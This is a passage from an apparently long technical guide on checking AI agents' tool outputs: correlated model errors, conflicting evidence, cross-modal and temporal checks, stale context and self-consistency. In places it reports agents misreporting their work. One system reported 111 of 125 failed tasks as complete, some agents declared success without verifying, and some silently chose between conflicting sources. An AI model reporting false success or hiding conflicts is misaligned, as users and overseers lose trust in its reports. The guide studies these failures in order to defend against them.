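Every pair of models on HuggingFace and 97.5% of pairs on Helm matched more often than random guessing would predict. Kim and colleagues found similar results in a third dataset, in which 20 models rated how well 1,800 pairs of résumés and job descriptions fitted. When one model rated a candidate higher than a human had, other models tended to as well. Part of that correlation may come from the human ratings, since an unusual rating makes every model appear to err in the same direction.

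If B is independently wrong 8% of the time, as in the earlier example, raising *s* from 10% to 60% lowers the hit rate only from 99.2% to 95.2%. But many of the same questions are probably hard for different language models. If B were wrong on half of the questions that A got wrong, the hit rate with *s* at 60% would fall to 70%.

Models made more similar errors when they came from the same company or shared an underlying architecture. On HuggingFace, each factor raised the match rate by about 7 percentage points. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. A builder who picks the two best models available may therefore get less independent answers than expected, even if the models come from different companies.

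Some of this similarity may not reflect real errors. If a question's answer key is wrong, two models that give the correct answer are counted as agreeing on a wrong one, and this would happen more often with good models. Multiple-choice questions also offer few wrong answers, some of them designed to be tempting, so the match rate for open questions could be quite different.

Asking a second model to judge the first model's answer has much the same weakness. Kim and colleagues used the most accurate model from each company as a judge and counted another model's answer as correct if it matched the judge's. This method overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than the judge, because mistakes they shared with the judge counted as correct. It also underestimated the accuracy of stronger models, because their correct answers counted as wrong when the judge's own answer was wrong.

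### Two tools with one source

Two search tools that use the same index share its gaps and outdated pages. If a company changed its chief executive yesterday and the index still holds last week's page, both tools may return the old name. A second tool therefore does little to catch errors in the indexed data, but it can catch faults that the first tool introduces, such as a bad ranking or a cut-off list of results.

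The same is true of two wrappers around one API. A second wrapper might expose faults in the first, but it would pass on the same faulty data from the API. Such data caused most of the silent failures that Singh and colleagues confirmed.

Two products built on the same language model are an even clearer case. On Helm, a Llama model that handles images and the related text-only model gave the same answer on 97% of the questions that both got wrong. Such links are not always public. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, which were about 22% of all the questions. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the two. A builder who compared the answers of these two companies' tools would have caught almost none of those errors.

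Even unrelated tools can receive the same bad request, because the same agent calls them. In the car-search example in the first section, models asked for used cars when the user wanted certified pre-owned ones. A second car-search site would have returned used cars too, so comparing the two sites' results would not have revealed the error.

Documentation can reveal some of these connections, but checking actual errors is more reliable. The builder collects cases where A is known to be wrong and counts how often B gives the same wrong answer. If A is wrong 5% of the time, checking about 1,000 of its answers should turn up about 50 errors. If B repeats 25 of them, its true repeat rate is probably between 36% and 64%. This range is wide, but it shows that the hit rate is far below 99%.

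The correct answers have to come from a source other than A and B. Knight and Leveson point out that two earlier experiments assumed an output was correct whenever both programs agreed, so those experiments might have missed an error that both programs made.

This test becomes impractical when errors are extremely rare. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify the independence assumption at the reliability that life-critical software needs. Most agent tools fail far more often than that, so the test is still practical for them.

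### What agents do with contradictory results

If two tools return contradictory answers, the agent may still ignore the contradiction. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes conflicting evidence as one of eight situations in which an agent should stop and consult the user. The researchers tested 17 models on 30 pairs of tasks for this situation. In one version of each task, all the information was consistent and the agent should complete the work. In the other, the researchers changed the data so that one tool's result contradicted another result or something the user had said.

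In one task, the agent had to match two peaks in a user's heart rate with records of the user's location and symptoms. In the altered version, the GPS log gave inconsistent locations for the second peak. In another task, the agent had to check a policy document's version before writing a briefing from it. The file's metadata listed the version as 2024, but the official registry listed it as 2025.

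To pass the altered version, an agent had to tell the user clearly that the sources disagreed. If the task required an action, such as sending an email, the agent also had to hold back the disputed action. An agent failed if it silently picked one source, or if it acted first and mentioned the problem afterwards. Another language model judged the final message. Across all eight situations, its verdict matched the human annotators' majority verdict on 196 of 200 responses.

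Each score below is the share of pairs in which a model both completed the consistent version and flagged the conflict in the altered one.

| Score | Models |
|---|---|
| 40.0% | Claude Opus 4.7 |
| 36.7% | Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| 33.3% | GPT-5, GLM-5, GPT-OSS 120B |
| 30.0% | GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| 26.7–26.9% | GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 |
| 23.8% | GPT-5.2 |
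| 15.4–16.9% | GPT-4o, MiniMax M2.5, Kimi K2.5, GPT-5.1 |

The average was 28%, the lowest of the eight situations. A policy that chose at random between acting and refusing could score up to 25%, and five models scored lower. The models could usually do the work, and on average they passed the consistent versions 43 percentage points more often than the conflicting ones. Even Opus 4.7 flagged the conflict in only about half of the pairs where it had completed the consistent version.

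The ranking is much less certain than the average. Each model attempted each task once, and with only 30 pairs, one pair changes a score by 3.3 points. The scores also combine conflicts between two tools with conflicts between a tool and the user, and Liu and colleagues did not balance the two kinds. An agent may more readily question one of two databases than tell users they are mistaken, or the reverse.

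Across the three situations in which the problem appeared only in a tool's results, 74% of failures came after the agent had received the result that revealed it. Some agents may therefore have noticed the contradiction and resolved it without flagging it. That could be sensible if one source is clearly more authoritative, but the user would not know there had been any doubt.

When Yang and colleagues gave agents corrupted results, the agents also rarely told the user about a conflict, even when their reasoning contained the correct value.

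That study also included tasks in which an agent used two tools in sequence. The agent first used a search engine or another model to find a fact, then used a code tool to calculate something from it. When both tools returned correct results, six models answered more than 98% of these tasks correctly. When the researchers corrupted both tools, accuracy fell to between 20% and 26%. Adding a tool creates a cross-check only if it answers the same question as another tool, and here the code tool answered a different question from the first tool.

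*KC-Bench* (2026) tested nine newer models, including GLM-5.2 and MiniMax-M3, on conflicts between user instructions, the model's own knowledge and information from the environment. No model performed consistently across the different kinds of conflict. For example, a model that could correct a false fact was not necessarily good at noticing inconsistent identities or dates. In some simulated cases, the agent called a tool without first resolving the conflict.

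These results suggest that the harness should compare the tools' answers and tell the model explicitly when they disagree. In the study by Liu and colleagues, agents averaged 56% when an essential tool returned an error, compared with 28% when the evidence conflicted. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues found that agents reported failures honestly when the tool's response signalled them. Neither study tested an alarm generated by comparing two tools, so it is unclear whether agents would respond as well to one.

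## Comparing evidence from different modalities

A second tool is a good check on the first only if the two make different mistakes, and tools that read the same kind of data often make the same ones. A modality is a kind of data, such as text, images, sound, touch or structured records. Tools that use different modalities are more likely to fail independently, because different conditions cause their errors. Sun and colleagues list poor lighting and camera noise as typical causes of errors in image recognition, and background noise as a typical cause in speech recognition. A dark room can make an object detector miss objects without affecting a microphone.

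### Two ways to compare

A program cannot subtract a sentence from a photograph, so the builder has to make the two comparable.

One way to compare evidence from two modalities is to **translate both into the same form**. Suppose a warehouse database lists six crates on a shelf, and a camera photographs that shelf. An object detector lists the objects in the photograph, and the harness compares the number of crates in that list with the number in the database. The result is easy to interpret, but the detector can also make mistakes. The comparison also misses anything the common form leaves out, such as whether these are the right six crates.

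The other way is to **predict one modality from the others** and measure the error. If a camera shows a robot's hand pressing on a table, a trained model can estimate what the force sensor should read. For a modality *m* with reading *x* and prediction *x̂*, the check raises an alarm when

*‖x − x̂‖ > τ*,

where τ is a threshold set separately for each modality. This works for signals that are hard to describe in words, but the model needs many examples of the modalities recorded together.

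### A robot that drops a faulty sensor

*Detect, Reject, Correct* (Lee, Tan and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot controller that uses prediction errors to find a corrupted sensor. The researchers started from the premise that even a broken sensor can return valid values. Their robot had a colour camera, a depth camera (which measures distance), a force sensor in its wrist, and readings of its hand's position and speed.

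1. **Train.** A neural network compresses the four inputs into one shared summary and learns to rebuild the colour image, depth image and forces from it. At each training step, the researchers also removed one of these three inputs and trained the network to produce nearly the same summary without it.
2. **Detect.** When the robot is working, the network rebuilds each input and measures the error. One corrupted input can distort the shared summary and make healthy inputs look wrong too. If several errors exceed their thresholds, the system blames the input whose error is the most standard deviations from its average in training.
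3. **Reject.** The system discards that input.
4. **Correct.** The network recomputes the summary from the remaining inputs, and the controller uses it in place of the full one.

The task was to push a 1.4 cm wide square peg into a hole with 1 mm of clearance. The researchers ran it in simulation and corrupted one sensor at a time, for example by rotating an image, covering part of it with a black box, or adding noise to the forces. With no sensor corrupted, the robot succeeded in 96.7% of attempts. Each success rate below comes from 150 attempts.

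| Corrupted sensor | Detection (AUROC) | Success using the corrupted input | Success after dropping it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour image | 0.98 | 29.3% | 80.7% |
| Depth image | 1.00 | 0.7% | 82.0% |
| Force | 0.97 | 81.3% | 78.0% |

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen corrupted input has a larger error than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing would score 0.5.

Dropping a corrupted image helped greatly, but dropping a corrupted force reading did not. Lee and colleagues suggest that the controller may have been ignoring force. Force data was still valuable as a backup, since a version of the system that never had it succeeded only 44.7% of the time after dropping a corrupted depth image.

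Detecting corrupted images was easier than coping without them. The researchers added the same detection method to an older model, which spotted corrupted colour images almost as well (0.97). It succeeded 50.0% of the time when it used those images and 8.7% when it dropped them. Like Llama with Zhang and colleagues' filter, the older model could not work well without the input it had lost.

The detection scores probably overstate how well this method would catch a plausible error. The network rebuilds each image from a summary that includes that same image, so a large reconstruction error may only mean that the image looks unlike the training data. Black boxes and rotated frames do look unlike that data, but a clear image from the wrong moment might not, and the researchers did not test one.

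### Judging a tool's output against an image

In 2024, Sun and colleagues used vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, to check tool outputs against camera images. They took two tools from an existing robot system and tested on ALFRED, a benchmark of simulated household chores. An object detector listed what was in view, and an action planner proposed the next move, such as picking up a pillow. The model received the camera image, the task and the tool's output, and had to accept or reject the output. It was supposed to accept outputs whose mistakes were harmless.

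The best F1 score was 69 on the 214 detector cases (GPT-4o) and 65 on the 490 planner cases (Gemini 1.5 Pro). F1 combines recall, which is another name for the hit rate, with precision, the share of alarms that are real:

*F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)*.

An F1 score of 69 could mean that precision and recall are both 69%, or that recall is 95% and precision only 54%. The paper does not specify whether a rejection counts as the positive result. If rejections do count as positive and half the outputs were faulty, a check that rejected everything would score 67.

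Even on a generous reading, this would be a poor alarm. If precision and recall are both 69% when half the outputs are faulty, the alarm also flags 31% of correct outputs. At a fault rate of one in 20, which is more realistic for a working tool, only about one alarm in ten would indicate an actual fault.

The models' main weakness was rejecting acceptable outputs. They noticed when the detector had made many mistakes, but struggled to tell which mistakes mattered, and their accuracy was extremely low when the detector had made none. A checklist of common failures helped with the planner, raising Gemini's score from 49 to 63 when it answered without reasoning first, but made little difference with the detector.

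Both models are now old, but the problem is still common. *RSure-Agent* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) studied 1,229 runs by agents that analyse satellite images. In 23–41% of the tasks that relied on a tool's reading, depending on the benchmark, the tool ran normally but gave a wrong reading. In 82–93% of those tasks, the error reached the final answer.

Their remedy is to make each tool return evidence that a model can compare with the image. In one task, a tool measured the area of small vehicles as 506.6 square metres. That number passed the automatic checks and would be hard to judge from the photograph. But the tool also returned an outline of the region it had measured, which covered a swimming pool. With a corrected outline, the area was 34.2 square metres.

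The verifier in this system is the agent's own model, run in a separate conversation and given the image, the tool's evidence and a record of the tool's performance on similar tasks. It reduced the share of errors that reached the final answer by 21 to 26 percentage points. A builder can copy the most useful part with little effort by having a tool return the box, outline or page region behind its answer.

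### When a tool reports success but the screen shows a failure

Computer-use agents operate ordinary software by clicking and typing. Suppose one is filing a travel expense claim and calls a tool to press "Submit". The tool returns `status: success`, but the screenshot shows the form still open, with a red message under the date field: "Receipt date cannot be in the future."

The harness can catch this in five steps:

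1. Before the click, record what should appear if it works, such as a confirmation page with a claim number.
2. Click, and save the tool's message.
3. Wait for the page to stop changing, then take a screenshot.
4. Translate both results into an answer to the same question: has the system accepted the claim? The message suggests yes, and the screenshot shows no.
5. Mark the claim as unconfirmed and give the agent both pieces of evidence.

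The tool's message may be literally true, because the tool did press the button. The agent's mistake is to take the click as proof that the claim was accepted. The fourth step therefore compares answers about the claim rather than the click.

In *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* (2026), Shao, Liu and colleagues confirmed 335 failures in 40 open-source applications, 119 of which produced wrong behaviour without stopping or raising an error. They also examined Skyvern, a web agent in which one function performs an action and immediately returns `completed=True` without checking the page again. Agents pass such mistakes on to users. In *Beyond Sequential Interaction* (2026), a multi-agent system failed 125 computer tasks and reported 111 of them as complete.

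Deciding what to check before looking at the result matters because it is easy to find signs of success after the fact. In *Don't Act Blindly* (2026), the agent states the expected effect of each action and then checks it against the screen. In *SCOUT* (2026), before seeing the agent's attempt, a verifier lists what to check and whether the evidence would appear on the screen or on disk.

Timing causes false alarms. Shao and colleagues describe an agent whose keyboard tool reported success before the operating system had redrawn the screen, so the next screenshot showed the old state. In the expense example, a screenshot taken too early would make an accepted claim look rejected. *EchoPath* (2026) deals with this by allowing four verdicts:

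- **succeeded**: the expected result is visible, or other direct evidence proves it
- **progressed**: the screen has moved towards the goal
- **pending**: the operation still seems to be settling
- **blocked**: an error message, the wrong window or an unchanged screen prevents the next step

An action can succeed without visibly changing the screen. The prompt in *Reflection with Action-Induced Visual Differences for Desktop GUI Agents* (2026) gives the example of clicking a colour before drawing.

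The screen can also suggest success when the action has failed. *GUI vs. CLI* (2026) found that some agents completed a plausible series of clicks and declared success without checking that the exported file existed. The harness should check the file or saved record as well as the screen for anything the user needs to keep.

### Comparing the screenshot with the page structure

A browser agent can also compare a page's structure with a screenshot of the page. The structure is the browser's description of the buttons, fields and text. Many agents read a shorter version called the accessibility tree, which browsers maintain for screen readers. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) notes that many sites describe their elements incompletely, so some agents combine the tree with screenshots.

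*A11y-Compressor* (2026) describes a case in which an accessibility tree and screenshots led to different errors on a flight-booking page covered by a privacy dialog. The agent using the tree did not realise that the dialog blocked the page, and tried to use the controls behind it. The agent using screenshots recognised the dialog but clicked in the wrong place. The image was better evidence of what was in front, but the tree would have been a better source for the button's identity.

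Most of the applications that Shao and colleagues studied could not compare screenshots with the page structure, because 58% used only screenshots and 15% used only the page structure. The other 27% used both.

Comparing modalities can also protect against deliberate deception. *Hallucination as Exploit* (2026) describes a system that requires evidence from sources such as screen text, interface elements and page structure before an agent takes a sensitive action. Without the cross-modal comparison, 40% of attacks of one type got past the system.

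But the page screenshot and the page structure can both omit the same information. *ScaleCUA* (2025) reports that the page-screenshot function in common automation tools leaves out menus and dialogs that the browser draws outside the page structure. If the expense system showed its rejection in such a dialog, a screenshot of the whole desktop would include it, but the page screenshot and the page structure would not.

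### Models that favour the text

When a model makes the comparison, it may simply base its answer on the text. In *Words or Vision*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025) gave ten models an image, a question and a short text that was correct, false or irrelevant, with a warning in the prompt that the text might contain errors. For questions where a model's answer from the image alone differed from its answer from the text alone, they measured how often it gave the text-based answer when it had both, excluding cases where it gave a third answer.

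| Model | Sided with false text: everyday photographs | Sided with false text: brand of a web page |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 9.6% | 1.0% |
| GPT-4o | 27.1% | 0.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 52.4% | 7.5% |
| Molmo-7B-D | 59.4% | 60.4% |
| Claude Haiku | 82.7% | 6.4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 85.5% | 59.2% |

The web-page test is closer to what a browser agent does. Each model saw a screenshot and the page's HTML, where the researchers had inserted a false brand name, as phishing sites sometimes do. Molmo's accuracy fell from 87.4% to 41.4%, while GPT-4o's barely changed.

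Instructions did little to reduce the bias toward text. Qwen2-VL-7B followed the text 16.8% of the time when told to focus on the text, and 14.2% when told to focus on the image. Placing the text before the image made the bias worse.

Later work suggests that this bias varies with the conditions. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) found that models favoured text in some tests and images in others, depending on the dataset, the order of the inputs and the mix of evidence. *Beyond Modality Preference* (2026) gradually blurred the images shown to a Qwen3 model. The model's accuracy from the image alone declined slowly, but when a false text was present, the model switched abruptly to the text's answer. A harness that shrinks screenshots to save money could therefore weaken its comparison of text and images without an obvious drop in how well the model reads the screenshots. Builders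 need to test the comparison with their own images and prompts.

Seeing an image may still help a model keep a correct answer when a tool is wrong. *ToolGate* (2026) found that wrong tool output turned a model's correct answer into a wrong one in 13.9% of 309 cases. In *MemToC*, by contrast, small models abandoned most of the correct answers they had given from memory. The two studies used different models and tasks, and the *ToolGate* figure relies on automatic labels that differed between two runs on 35% of cases. But the contrast fits the earlier pattern that models check a tool better when the evidence is in their input.

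Some agents are designed to favor one modality over another. *Reflection with Action-Induced Visual Differences for Desktop GUI Agents* prompts its model to trust a written description of the screen changes "absolutely" if it conflicts with the screenshots. The description may usually be more accurate, but this rule makes the agent ignore the conflict, which could be a sign of a tool error.

### Contradictions that models do not see

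A model can't resolve a contradiction it has not noticed. *Multimodal Inconsistency Reasoning (MMIR)* (Yan, Fan and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can find contradictions inserted into web pages, slides and posters. One product page, for example, names IKEA as the brand in one place and Lorell everywhere else. Across 534 examples, o1 identified the conflicting elements 51.4% of the time and GPT-4o 33.1%. None of the four open models exceeded 18%.

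Every example contained an error, so the test did not measure how often models raise false alarms. It also included contradictions between two texts or two images. Newer models may well do better. Still, accuracy fell sharply as the number of elements on a page grew, which is a useful warning about clutter. A builder can reduce that number by cropping the screenshot to the relevant form or message.

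GPT-4o's accuracy rose to 47.8% when Yan and colleagues supplied written descriptions of the elements as answer options. The gain suggests that listing an image's elements in words can help a model compare the image with text, although the options also made guessing easier.

These results favour reading the screenshot and comparing it with the tool's message in separate steps. One model call describes the cropped screenshot without being given the message, so the message cannot influence the description. Code then compares the description with the message. If the screenshot should contain an exact string, such as a claim number, ordinary text recognition may be enough. This design is an inference from the experiments, so a builder should test it against a single call that receives both the screenshot and the message.

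### When one modality lacks the evidence

Sometimes the second modality cannot show whether a tool's output is correct. In *ToolGate*, an automatic annotator judged that the image could confirm or refute only 802 of 1,000 tool outputs. A photograph of a shelf can show six crates, but not who owns them or whether another crate is hidden behind them.

Screenshots can also leave out information an agent needs. Shao and colleagues describe a web agent that repeatedly failed to find a table column because it had to scroll sideways to see it. In another case, an agent tried to send a WhatsApp message while its own transparent status window covered the send button. The button was visible in the screenshot, but a screenshot doesn't show which window will receive a click. The click went to the status window, and the message was never sent.

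A check that compares evidence from different modalities needs a "cannot tell" result as well as agreement and conflict. If the harness counts missing evidence as agreement, a hidden error will look like a confirmed result. Counting it as conflict will raise an alarm for every obstructed view.

Different modalities can also be wrong for the same reason. For example, if the browser tool captures the wrong tab, the screenshot and the page structure will match, but both will come from the wrong page. To catch this, the harness needs evidence from outside that browser session, such as a confirmation email or a record in the company's accounts.

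## Comparing results over time

The comparisons so far require a second source. A harness can also compare a tool's latest result with its earlier ones, which requires only a log. The true value may have changed between calls, so a difference is not necessarily an error, and the builder has to decide how much the value could have changed in that time. Repeating a call before anything can change is a separate check.

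### How far a value can move

Suppose a tool reports the position of a robot whose top speed is 2 metres per second. In half a second, the robot can travel at most 1 metre. If two reports half a second apart place it 4 metres apart, something is wrong. In general, the check raises an alarm when

*|x₂ − x₁| > r × Δt + 2ε*,

where *x₁* and *x₂* are the two readings, *r* is the fastest rate at which the true value can change, Δt is the time between the readings, and ε is the largest measurement error that a working tool makes. The error counts twice because the two readings can be off in opposite directions. If the reported position is accurate to 5 cm, the limit is 1.1 metres.

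This is the first section's 2ε rule with an allowance for movement, and it holds only if *r* and the timestamps are right. Δt must be the time between the measurements, not between their arrivals. If a robot moving at full speed takes two readings two seconds apart, and a slow network delivers them half a second apart, the robot will seem to have moved 4 metres in half a second.

The limit grows with Δt, so the check is weaker when readings are infrequent. With a reading every three seconds, the limit is 6.1 metres, and the check misses a false 4-metre jump in a parked robot's reported position.

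The harness can also accept a lasting error after the first alarm. If it compares each reading with the one before, the next reading will agree with the wrong one and pass. If it compares each reading with the last one it accepted, the allowed difference grows with time, and the 4-metre error passes after about two seconds. The harness should keep the alarm open until other evidence shows whether the reading is wrong.

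Many of the results that agents read have limits on how they can change, even though they are not physical measurements. A running total of downloads cannot fall, a parcel cannot go from "delivered" back to "packed", and a customer's date of birth should not change. A builder can write these limits as a list of allowed changes.

### Values that should have changed

A cache stores earlier answers so that a server doesn't have to compute them again. If a share-price tool's cache is broken, the tool may return 41.20 on every call for an hour while the real price changes. The rule above never raises an alarm, because a change of zero is always within the limit.

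Catching this requires a minimum rate of change as well as a maximum. Ocean scientists routinely check for sensors that jam or jump. IOOS (2020), the US ocean-observing programme, strongly recommends a rate-of-change test and a flat-line test in its manual for temperature and salinity data. NOAA, the US ocean and weather agency, lists minimum and maximum rates of change among its standard thresholds.

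The minimum is harder to set, because a value often stays the same for good reasons. A parked robot does not move, and some shares trade only a few times a day. The check works better when something else shows that the value should have changed. If an agent has just updated a customer's address, the next lookup should return the new one. *ActFovea* (2026), a safeguard for robots, treats replayed camera images as a fault and compares them with the robot's recent actions and its readings of its own movement. An image that stays the same after the arm has moved is probably old.

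Some tools also return the time of their last update, which the harness can compare with the current time. This helps only if the timestamp shows when the tool obtained the data, rather than when it answered the call.

### Results that expire in the agent's context

A stale copy can also sit in the agent's context, the text that the model reads before each step. In this case the tool was right when the agent called it, but the result is wrong by the time the agent uses it. Liu, Fang and Qian (2026), in *When Agent Context Goes Stale*, define an observation *oᵢ* of a resource *R* as stale at step *j* if it is still in the context and

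*oᵢ ≠ readⱼ(R)*,

where *readⱼ(R)* is what the agent would get by reading *R* again at that step.

In their example, an agent reads a shop's settings and sees that orders of 100 or more ship free. Someone then lowers the threshold to 50. When a user asks about an order of 60, the agent relies on the old reading and answers that the order does not qualify.

The researchers built 40 question-answering tasks in which a file changed just after the agent had read it. They tested the agent with no help, with a one-line alert that the file had changed, with a tool that showed the changes and that it had to use before answering, and with their own system, Concord. Concord records the version of each file the agent reads. When a file changes, Concord corrects the old text in the agent's context if the edit is small. Otherwise, it removes the text and prompts the agent to read the file again.

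| Model | No help | Alert | Display of changes | Concord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20 | 26 | 36 | 40 |
| GLM 5.2 | 15 | 23 | 31 | 40 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24 | 31 | 38 | 40 |

Each figure is the number of correct answers out of 40. All three models answered all 40 questions correctly when the files did not change, so the wrong answers came from stale text.

The alert helped mainly when it led the agent to look again. With GLM 5.2, agents that reread a file after an alert were right in 17 of 18 cases, compared with 6 of 22 for those that did not. Concord also used 46% fewer tokens (the units of text a model processes) than the display of changes.

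Concord's perfect score depends on favourable test conditions, because the prototype monitors only one editing tool and the test made its edits through that tool. Detecting changes made in other ways would require broader monitoring. Concord also doesn't correct summaries or plans that the agent has already written from the old text.

The harness cannot monitor the source behind many remote tools, so it has to decide when a result is too old to trust. Models are not good at deciding this themselves. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) tested models on conversations in which a user asked about something an earlier tool call had already answered. The researchers varied how much time had passed, and people judged whether the agent should call the tool again. The researchers kept 3,016 cases with a clear human preference and scored each model by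 averaging its accuracy on cases that needed a new call with its accuracy on cases that did not, so guessing would score 50%.

The models did about as well as guessing without timestamps, and none scored above 65% even when every message had one. Prompts that told models to consider the time helped most of them only a little, though further training on the task looked promising.

A safer approach is to give each tool's results a maximum age in the harness, which can delete or refresh a result once it passes that limit. The study's grouping of its 76 scenarios is a useful starting point for setting these limits. Stock markets and live auctions can change within seconds, bookings and forecasts change from time to time, and regulations hardly change.

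An expiry time cannot catch a result that becomes outdated before it expires. For example, an agent may have stored a user's home city as Lisbon when the user mentions a new commute in Oslo. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models notice such implicit conflicts and act on them. The best model scored 55.2%. Models often found the newer evidence but still accepted a question that assumed the old information was current.

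### Labels that change between views

Some properties should stay the same when other conditions change. An object's category doesn't change when a robot walks around it, so if an object detector labels the object a chair from one side and a couch from the other, at least one label is wrong.

Sun and colleagues cited *Semantic Curiosity for Active Visual Learning* (Chaplot, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) when they proposed inconsistency over timesteps as a cue. The 2020 study used the cue to choose training images rather than to flag errors. A simulated agent moved through scanned buildings while a detector labelled the objects in view. Software placed the labels on a floor map with a separate layer for each category. The agent earned a reward for every new mark on the map, so it earned more for an object that received two different labels than for an object that received one.

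The researchers then used this agent to collect 75,000 images, added correct labels and retrained a detector on them. On new buildings, the detector's AP50 score, a standard measure of detection accuracy from 0 to 100, was 39.96, compared with 37.4 when the agent had explored at random and 38.5 with the best rival method.

The gain is small and is only indirect evidence that an alarm would work. The reward also favoured finding more objects, whether or not their labels conflicted. The study did not measure a hit rate or a false-alarm rate. The simulator supplied perfect positions and distances, but with real sensors, a robot could mistake a chair and the couch beside it for a single object with two labels.

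In *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models*, Kang, Raghavan and colleagues (2020) tested whether such checks could serve as alarms. They noticed that detectors often lost a car in one video frame and found it again in the next. Their rule allows each object to appear or disappear at most once within *T* seconds, so a car that enters the picture, vanishes and returns within that time breaks the rule. They applied the same idea to a model that classifies heart rhythms, which should not switch from one diagnosis to another and back within 30 seconds.

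The team inspected 50 alarms from each check by hand:

| Check | Alarms where the model was wrong |
|---|---|
| Car vanishes and returns | 96% |
| Car appears only briefly | 88% |
| Heart rhythm switches back and forth | 100% |

The other alarms on the video came from the code that matches each car's box in one frame to its box in the next. Matching entities correctly matters as much here as when comparing two databases.

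These percentages measure precision, so they don't show how many errors the checks missed. But the checks did catch errors that confidence scores would not have flagged, including some with higher confidence than about 94% of the detector's detections. Each check took no more than 60 lines of code. The checks do need frequent data, however. Kang and colleagues did not use the flicker check on a driving dataset with two frames per second, because a car can enter and leave the scene between frames that far apart.

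### Plans that contradict the previous plan

The robots in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) plan several moves ahead, carry out the first few, then plan again, so consecutive plans overlap. A robot that intends to pass an obstacle on the left should not switch to the right and back again. But its plan should change as it gets new information, and no simple rule determines how much change is too much, so the researchers learned the limit from successful runs.

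The check has four steps:

1. Each time the robot plans, sample a batch of possible plans, since the planner is partly random.
2. Measure how far this batch differs from the previous one over the moves that both cover.
3. Add the difference to a running total for the task.
4. Raise an alarm if the total passes a threshold.

The running total can catch a robot that is slightly more erratic than usual throughout a task, even if no single change is large enough to stand out.

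To set the threshold, the researchers recorded the final totals from 50 successful runs in each simulated task and took the 95th percentile. This can guarantee a false-alarm rate of at most 5% if new successful runs resemble the recorded ones. A 5% guarantee takes at least 19 runs, but the researchers had only 10 for the one task with a physical robot. Even setting the threshold at the highest of those 10 totals would guarantee only a rate of at most 1 in 11, or about 9%.

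In a simulated task where two robots closed a box, the check caught 99% of failures and raised false alarms on 6% of successes, even though many runs used boxes of unfamiliar sizes. Methods that looked for unfamiliar camera images flagged every successful run with those boxes. On the physical robot, which pushed a chair, the check caught 8 of 10 failures and raised one false alarm in 10 successes.

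It did much worse when robots failed consistently, for example by smoothly putting an object in the wrong place. It caught only 44% of the failures in tests designed to produce such behaviour. Adding a vision-language model that analysed a video of the task raised this to 93%, but also raised the false alarm rate by 7 percentage points.

Newer versions such as *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) and *ActProbe* (2026) are faster because they compare single consecutive plans instead of sampling a batch. *VLA-FAIL* divides the difference between plans by the robot's speed, because a mismatch of a centimetre matters more in slow, precise work. It also smooths the score over time, so that one sensible change of plan does not raise an alarm.

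Seligmann and colleagues found that Agia and colleagues' measure was unreliable across tasks and robot models. They compared it with a new measure using the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect detector. On a drawer task with one model, the older measure scored 0.18 and the new one 0.83. In simulated tasks with the same model, the older measure did slightly better, at 1.00 against 0.96. Builders therefore cannot assume that a check that works well with one planner will work with another.

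The best kind of threshold is also unsettled. *FailureSpot* (2026) uses successful runs to set a threshold that varies during a task. Seligmann and colleagues keep theirs constant because some of their tasks vary greatly in length.

### Slow drift and constant bias

A check that limits the change at each step can miss an error that builds up over many steps. Suppose a sensor's reading drifts upward by 1% a step while the true value stays the same, and the check allows changes of up to 2% a step. Every step passes, but after 20 steps the reading is 22% too high, since 1.01²⁰ ≈ 1.22.

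Comparing each reading with a fixed earlier value catches the drift only if the total change has its own limit. If the builder instead compounds the 2% step limit over 20 steps, the check allows a rise of 49%, and the drift still passes. With a total limit of 5%, the alarm goes off at the fifth step. The builder can base this limit on how far the true value normally moves over the whole period, which is often much less than the compounded limit allows.

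The earlier value used for comparison has to stay fixed, because a rolling average of recent readings will drift along with the sensor. For values that change a lot, such as share prices, the harness can track a related answer that should barely change. For example, a literature database's count of papers from 2015 should be nearly the same every week, so a steady decline suggests the database is losing records.

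None of these comparisons catches a constant bias present from the start. A scale that always reads 3 kg too high will still report every change in weight correctly, and a detector that labels a van as a car in every frame will show no change between frames. Seligmann and colleagues warn of the same weakness in their own check, which can miss a robot that confidently stops or ignores its instructions. To expose a constant bias, the builder needs a known true value, such as a 10 kg test weight, or a source that does not share the bias.

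## Repeating the same call

A harness can also send the same request twice in quick succession. This requires no second tool, and the true value has almost no time to change between calls, so the comparison doesn't have to allow for real changes.

The meaning of a difference between repeated calls depends on the kind of tool. A language model generates text partly at random, so it may answer the same question differently each time, and the spread of its answers indicates how uncertain it is. A conventional API runs fixed code on stored data, so two identical requests should return the same result, and a difference suggests that one of them went wrong. Sun and colleagues proposed inconsistency over repeated trials as a cue, citing research on language models. The cue is weaker for conventional APIs because many of their silent faults recur on every call.

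### Sampling a language model

*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced a simple way to use repeated answers. In one of its questions, a cyclist on a 60-mile trip stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the model has to find the distance between the stops. Google's PaLM-540B left out the last 15 miles and answered 40. Two of the further answers the researchers sampled from the same model gave the correct distance, 25 miles.

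The method, self-consistency, has three steps:

1. Ask the model the same question several times, with its temperature (the setting that controls randomness) above zero.
2. Keep only the final answer from each response.
3. Choose the most common answer.

With 40 samples per question, this raised PaLM-540B's accuracy on the GSM8K word problems from 56.5% to 74.4%. Five or ten samples usually gave most of the gain.

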